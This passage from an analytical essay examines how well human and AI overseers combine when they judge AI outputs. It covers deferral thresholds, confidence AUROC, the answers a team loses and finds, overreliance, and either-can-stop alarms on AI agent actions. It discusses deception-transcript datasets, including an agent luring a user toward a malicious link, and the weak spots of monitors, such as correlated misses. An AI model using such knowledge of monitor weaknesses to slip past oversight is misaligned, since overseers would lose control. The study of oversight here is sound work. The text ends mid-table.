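They did not choose the threshold on separate data, as the procedure requires, and they name the lack of such data as a key limitation. They chose 0.62 because it gave one of the highest accuracies on the same 1,918 sentences they used to report the result. The p-value of 0.012 for the gain is somewhat too favorable because they calculated it as if they had fixed the threshold beforehand.

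I still wouldn't expect the whole gain to disappear on new sentences, because a range of other thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI. Jain and colleagues later collected new ratings from the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice, and the same threshold gave 90.3%, so the gain probably didn't come from a lucky first round of human ratings. But the sentences and the AI's verdicts were the same both times, so the repeat doesn't show how the threshold would do on sentences it wasn't chosen for.

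### Four items out of 85

Xu and colleagues did tune and test their rules on separate items. Their best rule used the human majority's answer only if human confidence was above one threshold and the AI's confidence was below another. They tried 101 values for each threshold on the tuning items, kept the best pair for each group of datasets, and applied those thresholds to the 952 test items.

| | Accuracy | Items gained over the AI |
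|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 68.9% | – |
| Rule tuned on separate items | 69.3% | 4 |
| Best threshold in hindsight | 69.5% | 6 |
| Union score | 77.8% | 85 |

The capture rate is 4/85, or 4.7%. The rule sent humans only 9 of the 85 items that they got right and the AI got wrong. Since the net gain was four, the rule must have lost about five items that the AI got right and the humans got wrong.

The hindsight figure comes from trying every threshold on the test items and keeping the best one. Nobody could choose a threshold this way in practice, but the figure helps explain the shortfall. The best threshold would have gained only two more items, and no threshold on this confidence score could have gained the remaining 79. Adding human confidence as a second signal didn't raise this limit.

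This figure is also fairer to compare with Jain and colleagues' result, since they too chose their threshold on the test items. The gain was 0.6 points here and 1.6 points in their study. Tuning on the test items added only 0.2 points here. If it added about as much in their study, most of their gain was real.

#### What so few items can show

Xu and colleagues planned their sample around the effect that Jain and colleagues found, and calculated that 1,500 items would give a 90% chance of detecting it. But they used 40% of their items for tuning, and the effect turned out to be a quarter as large. They put the study's power at 5.4%, meaning that a real gain of this size would reach significance about one time in twenty. That is about as often as a test at the usual 5% level gives a false positive when there is no gain.

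The 5.4% power figure comes from a formula for two separate samples, although the AI and the rule answered the same items. A paired comparison has more power, about 19%, but would still need around 6,500 test items to reach 80%. The rule changed the score on about 14 items, improving nine and worsening five. Chance would produce a split at least that favorable about one time in five, so the study doesn't show whether the rule helps.

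The test can still rule out a large gain, because the 95% interval for the net change runs from about 3 items lost to 11 gained, and 11 items would be only 13% of the headroom.

Three of the four items the rule gained came from FACTS Search, where it captured 27% of the headroom. The fourth came from GPQA Diamond, which has a fixed answer order. The rule gained nothing on the three deception datasets, which contain 28 of the 85 human-only items. Jain and colleagues' gain also came from a factual task, so the evidence that deferral works comes from checking facts rather than reading transcripts of misbehaving agents.

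### Why low confidence didn't find the right items

The AI's average confidence in each of the four cells shows part of the problem:

| Who was right | Items | Average AI confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 390 | 0.811 |
| Only the AI | 266 | 0.766 |
| Only the humans | 85 | 0.652 |
| Neither | 211 | 0.521 |

The AI was least confident on items that nobody got right, and sending those to a human changes nothing. The rule left 76 items with the AI that only the human got right, and the AI's average confidence on them was 0.700. A higher threshold would send more of these to the human, but also more of the items that only the AI got right, which are three times as common.

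Even a confidence score that predicts the AI's errors well doesn't predict whether a human will do better. On the 122 low-confidence test items of Xu and colleagues, the AI was right on 37.7% and the humans on 35.2%, so sending them all to the humans would have meant three fewer correct answers. In the fact-checking study, by contrast, people were right on 71.3% of the sentences that were hard for the AI.

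One remedy is to look for item features that favor people. In FACTS Search, all the questions that only humans got right could be answered with a single lookup, while the AI did well on questions that required chaining several facts. A rule could send single-lookup questions to people. Whether this would help depends on how many of those questions the AI already gets right, which Xu and colleagues don't report.

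#### Well calibrated and no use for deferral

On the deception transcripts, confidence didn't even predict the AI's own errors. AUROC measures this by comparing the confidence of each right answer with that of each wrong answer. If three right answers have confidence 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have 0.7 and 0.5, the right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

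Xu and colleagues tested 19 raw confidence measures and 20 calibrated versions on 306 deception transcripts. The best measure had an AUROC of 0.523, barely above chance. Its calibration error was only about five points, averaged over groups of answers with similar confidence, so anyone who checked only calibration would have approved it.

Many of these measures compare the AI's 20 separate answers, which Xu and colleagues had for only 30 of the 306 transcripts, so the results are less complete than the number of measures suggests. The AI's stated confidence, averaged over the answers that matched its final verdict, was available for all 306 and had an AUROC of 0.509. The 95% interval is about 0.43 to 0.59, so a weak signal is possible, though not a strong one.

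Better calibration wouldn't have helped. Shen proves that any strictly increasing adjustment of the scores leaves the AUROC unchanged. Such an adjustment preserves the order of the scores, so every threshold on the new scale defers the same items as some threshold on the old one. In Shen's tests, one model answered 89.2% of science questions correctly, but its AUROC was 0.509, barely above chance. Calibration reduced its average gap between confidence and accuracy from 6.8 to 5.1 points but didn't make its scores any better at separating errors from correct answers.

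Some calibration methods leave fewer possible thresholds. Isotonic regression, which Xu and colleagues used, can give the same value to answers that previously had different scores. In Shen's tests, it reduced the number of distinct confidence levels from an average of 20 to five.

In their discussion, Xu and colleagues attribute the small gains to poor calibration and suggest that better calibration methods would help. This is inconsistent with their appendix, which says that no such method can fix a score that doesn't discriminate. The appendix is right when the rule applies a threshold to a single score. But calibration matters when a rule compares the AI's confidence with the human's, or when someone sets the threshold directly from an acceptable error rate.

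It makes sense to choose the deferral score with the best discrimination and calibrate it afterwards. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) notes that researchers usually judge confidence scores for this purpose by AUROC rather than calibration error. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) found a persistent trade-off between discrimination and calibration across methods. A developer has to repeat the check for each new model. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 15 models, the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and newer models weren't always better calibrated than older ones.

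Even a respectable AUROC leaves people with a lot of work. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) report that published AUROCs for factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71, and found that it had to withhold 52% of its right answers to bring its error rate down to 5%. At an AUROC of 0.85, it still had to withhold about 28%. A deferral system would send all of those right answers to a human, who could at best confirm them.

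### Automate, defer or assist

Deferral is one of several ways to divide the work. The AI could decide every case, or people could decide every case after seeing the AI's assessment. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) presents a method for choosing among these arrangements without testing each one.

Their task was to classify statements based on Wikipedia as true or false. For each statement, OpenAI's model GPT-4o gave a calibrated probability $x$ that it was true. The key quantity is $V(x)$, the accuracy of people who have seen that probability. An AI deciding alone picks the likelier answer and is right with probability $\max(x, 1-x)$. The designer should therefore automate a statement when

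$$\max(x,\ 1-x) > V(x)$$

and otherwise leave it to a person. Agarwal and colleagues call $V$ a sufficient statistic because, under their assumptions, it is all that the designer needs to know about the people. How they search for evidence or what biases they have matters only through its effect on $V$.

The estimate of $V$ comes from 1,501 people who judged 30 statements each. When the AI's probability was 0.5, people were right 62% of the time, so their judgment added information. When the AI was confident, people did worse than if they had followed it, mainly because they trusted their own judgment too much. The best policy was to let the AI decide whenever its probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69.

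Agarwal and colleagues then tested this policy and several others on new participants:

| Who decides | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's assessment | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's assessment | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its assessment | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its assessment | 75.1% | 74.9% |

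The AI alone was right on 73.3% of statements. Deferral without assistance gained 1.4 points over the AI, and showing people the assessment added another 0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero. The assessment is least informative on the statements the AI defers to people. But if people have to make every decision, showing them the assessment adds about 3.5 points.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, which isn't quite true. People without the AI's assessment did 1.6 points better than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the AI tend to be easy for people too. The other predictions were off by 1.2 points or less, which is accurate enough to choose between policies that differ by several points, but not between those in the last two rows.

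#### A low capture rate from a good rule

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated that a classifier using both the AI's probability and the participants' own probability estimates could reach at most 75.3% accuracy, only 0.4 points above the best policy. The policy therefore achieved about 80% of the possible gain over the AI.

The same policy looks like a failure when measured against the union. People alone were right on 68.9% of statements and the AI on 73.3%, and their assessments were only weakly correlated. If their errors were independent, the union score would be about 92%, the headroom 18 points and the capture rate 9%. Most of that headroom would consist of disagreements that nobody could settle from the available signals. The comparison is approximate because the classifier used estimates that people gave after seeing the AI's probability, and independent estimates might have contained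 more information. Still, a capture rate as low as Xu and colleagues' 4.7% doesn't by itself show that a better rule was available.

#### The same people with a better AI

Because $V$ describes the people, Agarwal and colleagues could also estimate, without another experiment, what deferral would add to a newer model. In a 2026 revision of their paper, they replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had web access and was right on 86.4% of the statements.

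| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Share of statements deferred | 45.5% | 13.9% |
| Predicted gain over the AI | 2.3 points | 0.4 points |
| Human advantage on deferred statements | 5 points | 3 points |

The last row is the gain divided by the share deferred. With the newer model, people would get fewer statements and have a smaller advantage on each, so a deferral result for one model can't be carried over to its successor. Some of the 0.4 points may also come from bad labels. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of the newer model's apparent errors by hand and found that 12 had wrong or ambiguous reference answers.

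## Measuring what the team actually did

A deferral rule only selects an answer that the human or the AI has already given. A person working through a question with an AI can arrive at an answer that neither would have given alone, and can also abandon a correct answer that one of them had. Comparing the team's accuracy with the union score mixes these two effects.

### The gap identity

Suppose the human and the AI judge every item alone, and then judge it again as a team. Every item falls into one of four groups:

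| | Team right | Team wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **At least one right alone** | kept | lost |
| **Neither right alone** | found | missed |

The union score counts the top row and team accuracy counts the left column. The kept answers appear in both, so they cancel:

$$\text{union score}-\text{team accuracy}=\frac{(\text{kept}+\text{lost})-(\text{kept}+\text{found})}{N}=\frac{\text{lost}-\text{found}}{N}.$$

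This holds no matter how the team works, because it only involves sorting and counting. If the team never finds a new answer, the gap is Steiner's process loss.

In the ten-transcript example, the gap was one item because the team lost one right answer and found no new ones. In the 25-item example from Hemmer and colleagues, the gap of four items understates the loss, because the team lost seven right answers and found three new ones.

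A small gap between union score and accuracy can hide much larger losses, because the right answers a team finds offset the ones it loses. Suppose two teams each review 100 transcripts, and both have a union score of 90% and an accuracy of 88%. One loses two right answers and finds none, while the other loses ten and finds eight. Both have a gap of two points, but the second team lost one in nine of the right answers it started with. If those ten were alarms that one overseer had raised and the other had argued down, the small gap would be falsely reassuring. If a study reports only the two percentages, readers can't tell these teams apart, since any number of lost answers from 2 to 12 would fit.

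When both overseers are wrong about a yes/no item, they have given the same answer, so the team can get the item right only by rejecting an answer its members agreed on. A team that discusses only its disagreements will never do this.

### Eleven questions nobody got right

Two overseers working together may be able to solve items that both miss alone. Ruling this out assumes that the number of found answers in the identity is always zero. In the 1930s, three of Shaw's groups solved a puzzle that no individual had solved, which casts doubt on that assumption.

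More recently, besides testing their deferral rules, Xu and colleagues tried a method called subtask delegation on the 122 test items with low AI confidence. GPT-5-mini split each question into subtasks, answered them and gave its confidence in each answer. A person had to answer any subtask where that confidence was below 0.8, and could override the AI's answers to the others. GPT-5-mini then combined the results into a final answer.

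Eleven of the items came from Humanity's Last Exam. Neither the unassisted human majorities nor the AI got any of them right, so the union score was zero. Delegation produced two correct answers, one about a note in a Scarlatti sonata and one about the permeability of textiles. In both cases, the subtasks gave people something specific to look up.

Two correct answers are weak evidence. "Nobody" here means that neither the human majority nor the AI's most frequent answer was right, but one of the 33 individual human answers was. The delegation group had different people, so a second unassisted group might also have solved a question or two. Xu and colleagues write that only delegation scored above zero on these questions, but in their results, people who saw the AI's two likeliest answers also got two right. Regardless of the results on these eleven questions, the union score limits only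 procedures that choose between existing answers, not those that can produce new ones.

On the full set of 122 items, delegation lost far more correct answers than it found. The published accuracies give a lower limit for each count. On FACTS Search, for example, delegation was right on seven items that the AI got wrong, while unassisted majorities were right on only six of the AI's errors, so delegation must have found at least one correct answer that neither the AI nor the unassisted majority gave.

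| Dataset | Items | Right in the union | Right with delegation | Found, at least | Lost, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | 20 | 12 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| QuALITY | 16 | 12 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| BIG-Bench | 46 | 17 | 12 | 1 | 6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 12 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Three deception sets | 17 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| **All** | 122 | 65 | 36 | 4 | 33 |

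The team therefore got at least 33 items wrong that one or both overseers had answered correctly alone, which is more than the gap of 29 and about half of all the items they had known separately. The AI alone was right on 46 items, so the realized gain was minus ten.

The losses on the deception transcripts occurred because GPT-5-mini divided up the topic of each conversation instead of the question about it. In one transcript, a tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link while discussing gardening, and the model produced ten subtasks about topics like weeds and groundcover. None involved checking whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Xu and colleagues suggest telling the model to write subtasks about the assistant's behavior, which seems an easy fix, though they haven't tested it.

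Not every success shows people and AI working together. On QuALITY, delegation was right on 62.5% of items and unassisted people on 37.5%, but people received only 0.5% of the subtasks. GPT-5-mini did nearly all the work, and it was also right on 62.5% of items without delegation. To credit the collaboration with a correct answer, a study would have to check that the AI doesn't reach it by working through the same subtasks alone.

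### Assistance changes the answers being counted

Xu and colleagues tested a simpler kind of help with another group of raters, who saw GPT-5-mini's two likeliest answers to each low-confidence item, with a short explanation of each. When the AI's own verdict was right, individual accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. When it was wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, but that gain wasn't statistically significant.

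What happened to the union score depends on how one counts the human answers:

| | Unassisted | With the AI's top two answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Majority votes (122 items)** | | |
| Human and AI both right | 24 | 30 |
| Only the human right | 19 | 17 |
| Human accuracy | 35.2% | 38.5% |
| Union score | 53.3% | 51.6% |
| **Single ratings (366)** | | |
| Human and AI both right | 60 | 84 |
| Only the human right | 44 | 56 |
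| Human accuracy | 28.4% | 38.3% |
| Union score | 49.7% | 53.0% |

With majority votes, people became more accurate while the union score fell. They agreed with the AI more often when it was right, but corrected slightly fewer of its errors. With single ratings, both human accuracy and the union score rose. One possible reason for the difference is that raters who have seen the same wrong suggestion are more likely to settle on the same wrong answer, which then wins the vote. The union score fell by only two items, so the drop may well be noise. Still, it shows that human accuracy can rise without people catching more of the AI's mistakes.

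Xu and colleagues attribute the uneven gains to overreliance. When the AI's verdict was wrong, their raters adopted a suggestion from it 61% of the time. But assistance didn't make raters less accurate on those items, and the evidence that it helped more on the other items is weak. The two gains differ by about 12 points with a standard error of about 7, so the difference isn't significant at the 5% level.

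The average also combines opposite effects. With assistance, the number of items that majorities got right on FACTS Search fell from nine to six of 20, and the union fell from 12 to eight. On QuALITY, the majorities' score rose from six to nine of 16, and the union rose from 12 to 14. Xu and colleagues explain this by how much work it takes to check a suggestion. A suggested answer tells people what to look for in a long story, and they can then check it against the text. On tedious tasks, people may accept a wrong suggestion to save themselves the work.

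The AI's help also seemed to improve judgments of deception transcripts, with majorities right on 13 of 17 instead of nine. However, the assistant really was malicious in every case that Xu and colleagues cite as good use of a correct suggestion. The AI's warning may have made people reread the transcript, as the researchers believe, or it may just have made them more willing to accuse the assistant. Only results on harmless transcripts can distinguish these explanations.

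An assisted answer also comes from both the human and the AI. If the AI's first choice is wrong, its second is right, and the rater picks the second, the scoring counts the item as one that only the human got right, although the answer came from the AI. This is another reason to compute the union score only from answers that the human and the AI each gave alone, and to treat assisted answers as the team's work.

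#### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of assistance with an unassisted baseline, using a separate group of about 72 people for each. They analyzed the 280 sentences on which their fact-checker had low confidence. These three groups show the main pattern. The 45% is derived from the other two figures in its row and was not published.

| What raters saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Overall |
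|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Showing raters the AI's full output helped most when the AI was right and greatly reduced their accuracy when it was wrong. These effects nearly canceled, so overall accuracy doesn't reflect how much the raters' answers changed. Showing only the search results and quotes helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. A debate format, in which raters read one argument for each verdict, avoided overreliance but left their accuracy at 64.9%, slightly below the baseline. Those raters had about twice as much text to read as any other group and may have ignored it.

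Paying raters a bonus for accuracy didn't eliminate overreliance on the AI. Unassisted raters with a bonus did better on the sentences the AI got wrong, but raters who saw its reasoning and verdicts still accepted its mistakes.

Evidence alone was the only one of the nine formats to improve overall accuracy significantly, but its p-value of 0.023 misses the threshold of about 0.006 that a standard correction for nine comparisons would require. Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings with this format and used them in their deferral rule, which reached 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% using ratings from unassisted people. But the unassisted ratings came from an earlier round, and the new raters may have included people who had since practiced the task.

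#### When the raters improve

Practice likely explains much of that gain, given the results of a later wave. This time Jain and colleagues collected unassisted and assisted ratings over the same period, from the same pool of people. Unassisted accuracy on the low-confidence sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%, close to the 75.1% that raters with evidence had reached in the round that produced the 91.3% result. Evidence no longer produced a significant improvement. The deferral rule reached 90.5% with evidence and 90.3% without it. Raters who saw the full output and the AI's confidence did worse than unassisted raters, at 70.0%.

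Jain and colleagues conclude that complementarity is a "moving target". They compare whole waves, so some of the improvement could also come from weaker raters dropping out. Either way, raters in the later wave knew things that those in the earlier wave hadn't, and a union score from a team's first weeks would no longer describe the team. Assistance that helps newcomers may hinder experienced reviewers, so an organization would have to repeat the comparison as its reviewers gain experience.

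### Where right answers disappear

A team can lose a right answer at several points in a conversation. The AI may never state it, the person may reject it, or the person may accept it and then leave it out of the final answer. The total number of lost answers doesn't show where they were lost, and each kind of loss needs a different fix.

A large medical trial shows where part of the loss occurs. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of everyday medical problems. They had to decide what kind of care they needed, from self-care to an ambulance, and name conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three language models or to a control group that could use any source they would normally turn to at home. Four doctors who hadn't written the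 scenarios supplied the lists of relevant conditions.

The models did very well when they received the whole description themselves. With people in between, most of that performance disappeared:

| Stage | Share with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model's side of the conversation with a participant | 65.7% to 73.2%, depending on the model |
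| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% |

The union score can't be below the model's own accuracy, so here it would be at least 94.9%. The teams' accuracy was more than 60 points below that. The control group, which didn't use these models, did better than the teams.

On average, about 26 points were lost before the model had mentioned a relevant condition. Often the participant had left out symptoms that a doctor would have asked about. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 opened with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant supplied more symptoms later.

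At least another 34 points were lost after a relevant condition had appeared on the screen. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they picked out the relevant conditions only slightly better than someone choosing at random from the models' suggestions.

The trial can't break this second loss down further because participants gave only a final answer. The data don't show whether they rejected a correct suggestion or believed it for a while and then left it out. Asking them after each suggestion whether they found it plausible would separate the two, but it might make them think harder than they normally would.

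The comparison also favors the models somewhat, because their longer lists were more likely to include a relevant condition. List length can't fully explain the gap, though, because participants also did worse than the models at choosing a type of care, where everyone had to pick one of five options. The models were right in 56.3% of those cases, and participants using them were right in under 44.2%. All three models date from 2024. A newer model might ask for the missing symptoms, which would reduce the early losses, but people would still have to recognize the right suggestion.

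Bean and colleagues also repeated the test with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, and their scores on individual scenarios didn't predict how real people did. An oversight team that tests its procedure on simulated reviewers could therefore miss most of the loss.

### Answers before and after advice

To measure lost and found answers directly, researchers need three verdicts on each item: the person's own, the AI's own and the joint one. The simplest way to get them is to ask people for an answer, let them consult the AI, and ask again.

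In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) measured team performance with 192 people and an older OpenAI model. Each person answered four two-option questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, asked directly, was right on exactly three of each person's four. People were right 55% of the time at first and 71% after talking to the model. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so the realized gain was minus four points.

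According to the published counts, people got 72 answers right where the model's direct answer had been wrong. Their overall accuracy implies that they also got about 100 wrong where the model had been right, which explains the net figure. In 20 of the 72 conversations, the model itself had switched to the right answer and argued for it, so those were not human corrections. In another 40, people drew contradictions out of the model or pieced the answer together from its replies. People could check the model to some extent, but they rejected or misread too many of its right answers to benefit overall.

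Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. They did better than the others on the questions the model got wrong, and their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others. Their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly more than the other group's.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 in a meta-analysis. As Recchia and colleagues report, human-AI teams did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Teams usually beat both members when the human was more accurate, and fell short of the AI when the AI was more accurate. The studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction. All of these experiments predate current models, so the average doesn't predict how teams using current models will perform.

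A positive realized gain can also be less interesting than it looks. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people chatting with a language model outscored both the model and unassisted people. On the factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Much of the gain may have come from participants using their own answer when they knew it and copying the model's when they didn't. That strategy works on a quiz, but it wouldn't help an overseer who knows less than the AI on every question.

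The before-and-after design also has weaknesses. People may defend an answer once they have committed to it, and a second look can improve an answer even without the AI's advice. A comparison group that answers twice without seeing the AI would show how much of the change comes from the second look.

#### Harm and recovery

The change from first to final answer gives two useful rates. Let $a_H$ be the human's accuracy alone, $c$ the share of the human's right answers that the team gets wrong, and $r$ the share of the human's wrong answers that the team corrects. Then

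$$\text{team accuracy}=a_H(1-c)+(1-a_H)\,r.$$

Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) turn similar rates into targets in *Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*. In their system, the person and the AI exchange messages along with sets of plausible answers. An algorithm adjusts how readily the AI includes an answer in its set, so that over many problems it rarely omits a right answer the person already had and usually adds one the person had missed. The paper calls such an omission "counterfactual harm" and such an addition "complementarity", a narrower sense of that word than usual. The user decides how often the AI may omit the person's right answers and how often it may fail to add the ones they missed.

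The guarantee needs no assumptions about how people behave, but it covers only the set of answers that the AI displays, and a person can still choose a wrong one from it. The algorithm also needs the correct answer after each problem, which may be difficult to get in oversight. Both rates also use the human alone as the starting point. In the ten transcripts, the team kept all six of the reviewer's right answers and corrected two of the four wrong ones, so $c=0$, $r=0.5$ and team accuracy is 80%. By this measure the team did no harm, although it discarded the AI's right answer on item 7. A report on an oversight team should also give the two rates with the AI as the starting point.

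### Randomizing the advice

Some decisions happen only once. A judge who has ruled on a case without advice can't forget it and rule again with advice. Researchers can instead choose at random which cases come with advice and compare the results.

A harder problem is that the decision itself can hide the right answer. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) studied bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge either releases an arrested person without a deposit or imposes cash bail, which the person has to deposit to get out. Records show whether the police arrested a person again after a release without a deposit, but when the judge imposes bail, nobody learns what the person would have done if released without it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

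Random assignment allows a way around it. Here are invented results for 1,000 cases with advice and 1,000 without:

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released, then rearrested | 120 | 100 |
| Released, not rearrested | 480 | 460 |
| Cash bail, behavior if released unknown | 400 | 440 |

With advice, the judge made 20 fewer mistaken releases. Unnecessary bail is invisible in both groups. But chance decided which cases came with advice, so both groups should contain about the same number of people who would have stayed out of trouble. If the judge released 20 fewer of these people, 20 more of them must have received bail they didn't need. The advice therefore prevented 20 errors and caused 20 others. In general,

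$$\text{change in errors}=\text{change in mistaken releases}-\text{change in correct releases},$$

or here $-20-(-20)=0$. Both terms on the right come from observed cases. Someone who considers unnecessary bail more or less serious than a mistaken release can multiply the second term by a weight. The method assumes that the advice affects people only through the judge's decision, so the judge mustn't tell them about it.

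The real trial covered 1,891 first arrests. The advice came from a risk score based on age and criminal history, a much simpler tool than a language model. When the judge did not see the score's recommendation, the judge's decision differed from it in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation lowered that share by about 5.6 percentage points. The advice did not significantly reduce mistaken releases, unnecessary bail or total errors. Ben-Michael and colleagues call these interim results, from about 40% of the cases in the trial.

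They could also compare the judge with the score alone, but could estimate only a range for the difference, because the outcome is unknown whenever the score would have released someone who received bail. The range was still narrow enough to show that always following the score would have led to more unnecessary bail. The judge made better decisions than the score would have, and the score's advice still didn't help.

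Overseers of AI agents face the same problem when they block an action, because its consequences never occur. Investigators can sometimes establish from the agent's plan or code that the action would have done harm. A developer could randomize which actions reviewers judge with an AI's verdict, then use the permitted actions to measure whether reviewers make fewer errors with the verdicts than without them. The developer still couldn't calculate a union score or a capture rate, because for many of the blocked actions nobody would know which overseer had been right.

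## When the union is what the system delivers

Under an either-can-stop rule, an alarm from any one overseer is enough to halt or escalate an action, so the overseers don't have to agree on a verdict. A harmful action gets through only if every overseer misses it. The system therefore catches the union of their detections, and no oracle is needed to choose the correct verdict.

This holds only for harmful actions. A harmless action goes ahead only if neither overseer objects, so both have to be right about it. The union score counts it as solved if either one is right.

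### What a second alarm adds

Suppose 100 out of 100,000 actions are harmful. One overseer catches 80% of the harmful actions and another catches 70%, and each raises a false alarm on 5% of the harmless ones. If they err independently, the either-can-stop rule gives

$$\text{caught}=100\,(1-0.2\times0.3)=94, \qquad \text{false alarms}=99{,}900\,(1-0.95^2)\approx 9{,}740.$$

The first overseer alone would catch 80 harmful actions and raise 4,995 false alarms, so the second adds 14 catches and 4,745 false alarms, or 339 false alarms per catch. Adding the second overseer makes sense if missing a harmful action is worse than 339 false alarms. The pair's union score would be 99.7%, because at least one overseer is right about nearly every harmless action. But when either overseer can stop an action, the pair makes the right call on only 90.3% of actions.

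Some of the 14 extra catches come from raising more alarms. A second overseer that flagged a random 5% of actions would add one. The first overseer could also catch more if it lowered its alarm threshold. Assuming its scores for harmful and harmless actions follow normal distributions with the same spread, it would catch about 88 harmful actions at the threshold that produces 9,740 false alarms. Only about six of the 14 extra catches would then require a second overseer.

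The figure of 94 also depends on independence. If all we know is the two catch rates $d_1$ and $d_2$, the combined rate $D$ can be anywhere in the range

$$\max(d_1,d_2)\ \le\ D\ \le\ \min(1,\ d_1+d_2),$$

which here runs from 80% to 100%. It is 80% if the second overseer catches only actions that the first catches anyway, and 100% if it catches all 20 that the first misses. The false alarms can likewise number anywhere from 4,995 to 9,990.

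Testing both overseers on the same harmful actions narrows the range for their combined catch rate. If six of 100 actions get past both, the 95% Wilson interval for that rate is about 88% to 97%.

### When a panel can dismiss the alarm

Someone still has to deal with the 9,834 alarms. At five minutes each, that takes about 820 hours, so an organization will be tempted to have a panel review the alarms and stop only the actions it considers harmful. The panel then has to decide which alarms are correct, a choice that the either-can-stop rule avoided.

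In the example, both overseers catch 56 of the harmful actions, and only one of them catches another 38. Suppose the panel upholds every justified alarm that both overseers raised, but only half of those that one overseer raised. It also dismisses 90% of the false alarms. The system then stops far fewer harmless actions, 974, but it stops only 75 harmful ones. The first overseer alone, without a panel, would have stopped 80 harmful actions.

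Halting the action before the review prevents harm during the review, but it doesn't avoid this problem, because a panel that wrongly dismisses the alarm will let the action continue.

### Programs that failed together

Safety engineers faced the independence question when they tried to make software reliable through N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and the system compares their outputs. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and notes that people are experimenting with many versions again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write.

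Some of these systems worked much like an either-can-stop rule. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed, so one correct program was enough to expose the other's mistake. The Airbus A310 used two programs for its slats and flaps, and a large enough disagreement disconnected the system. That was acceptable because the crew had backup procedures for flying and landing without it. An AI agent may also need a backup procedure, since stopping halfway through a task can cause harm.

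Both examples come from *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), in which Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more test cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

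Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, there would have been about 126 cases of joint failure, a tenth of the actual number.

In one pair of versions, the Virginia program failed 2,297 times and the Irvine program failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, about two joint failures would be expected, but there were 325. Checking one program against the other would still have been useful, because joint failures were only about a third as common as failures of the better program. Multiplying the failure rates, however, would have predicted a reduction by a factor of more than 400.

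In a preliminary analysis, Knight and Leveson found that about half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, more than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. The programmers didn't need to talk to each other to make the same mistake, and students from both universities made the shared mistakes.

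The experiment covered one small program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs, and they didn't conclude that N-version programming was useless. Some supporters of N-version programming criticized them anyway. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses these critics of making inaccurate statements about the work.

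#### Easy and hard cases

Eckhardt and Lee in 1985, and Littlewood and Miller in 1989, offered a general explanation for joint failures: some inputs are harder than others. Applied to oversight, let $\theta_1(x)$ and $\theta_2(x)$ be the probabilities that the two overseers miss harmful action $x$, and let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be their average miss rates. Even if nothing else links their errors,

$$P(\text{both miss})=q_1q_2+\text{Cov}(\theta_1,\theta_2).$$

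The covariance is positive if the same actions are hard for both overseers to catch. In the 80%/70% example, suppose the first overseer catches 95% of one half of the harmful actions and 65% of the other half, and the second catches 90% and 50% of those same halves.

| | First half: both miss | Second half: both miss | Combined catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
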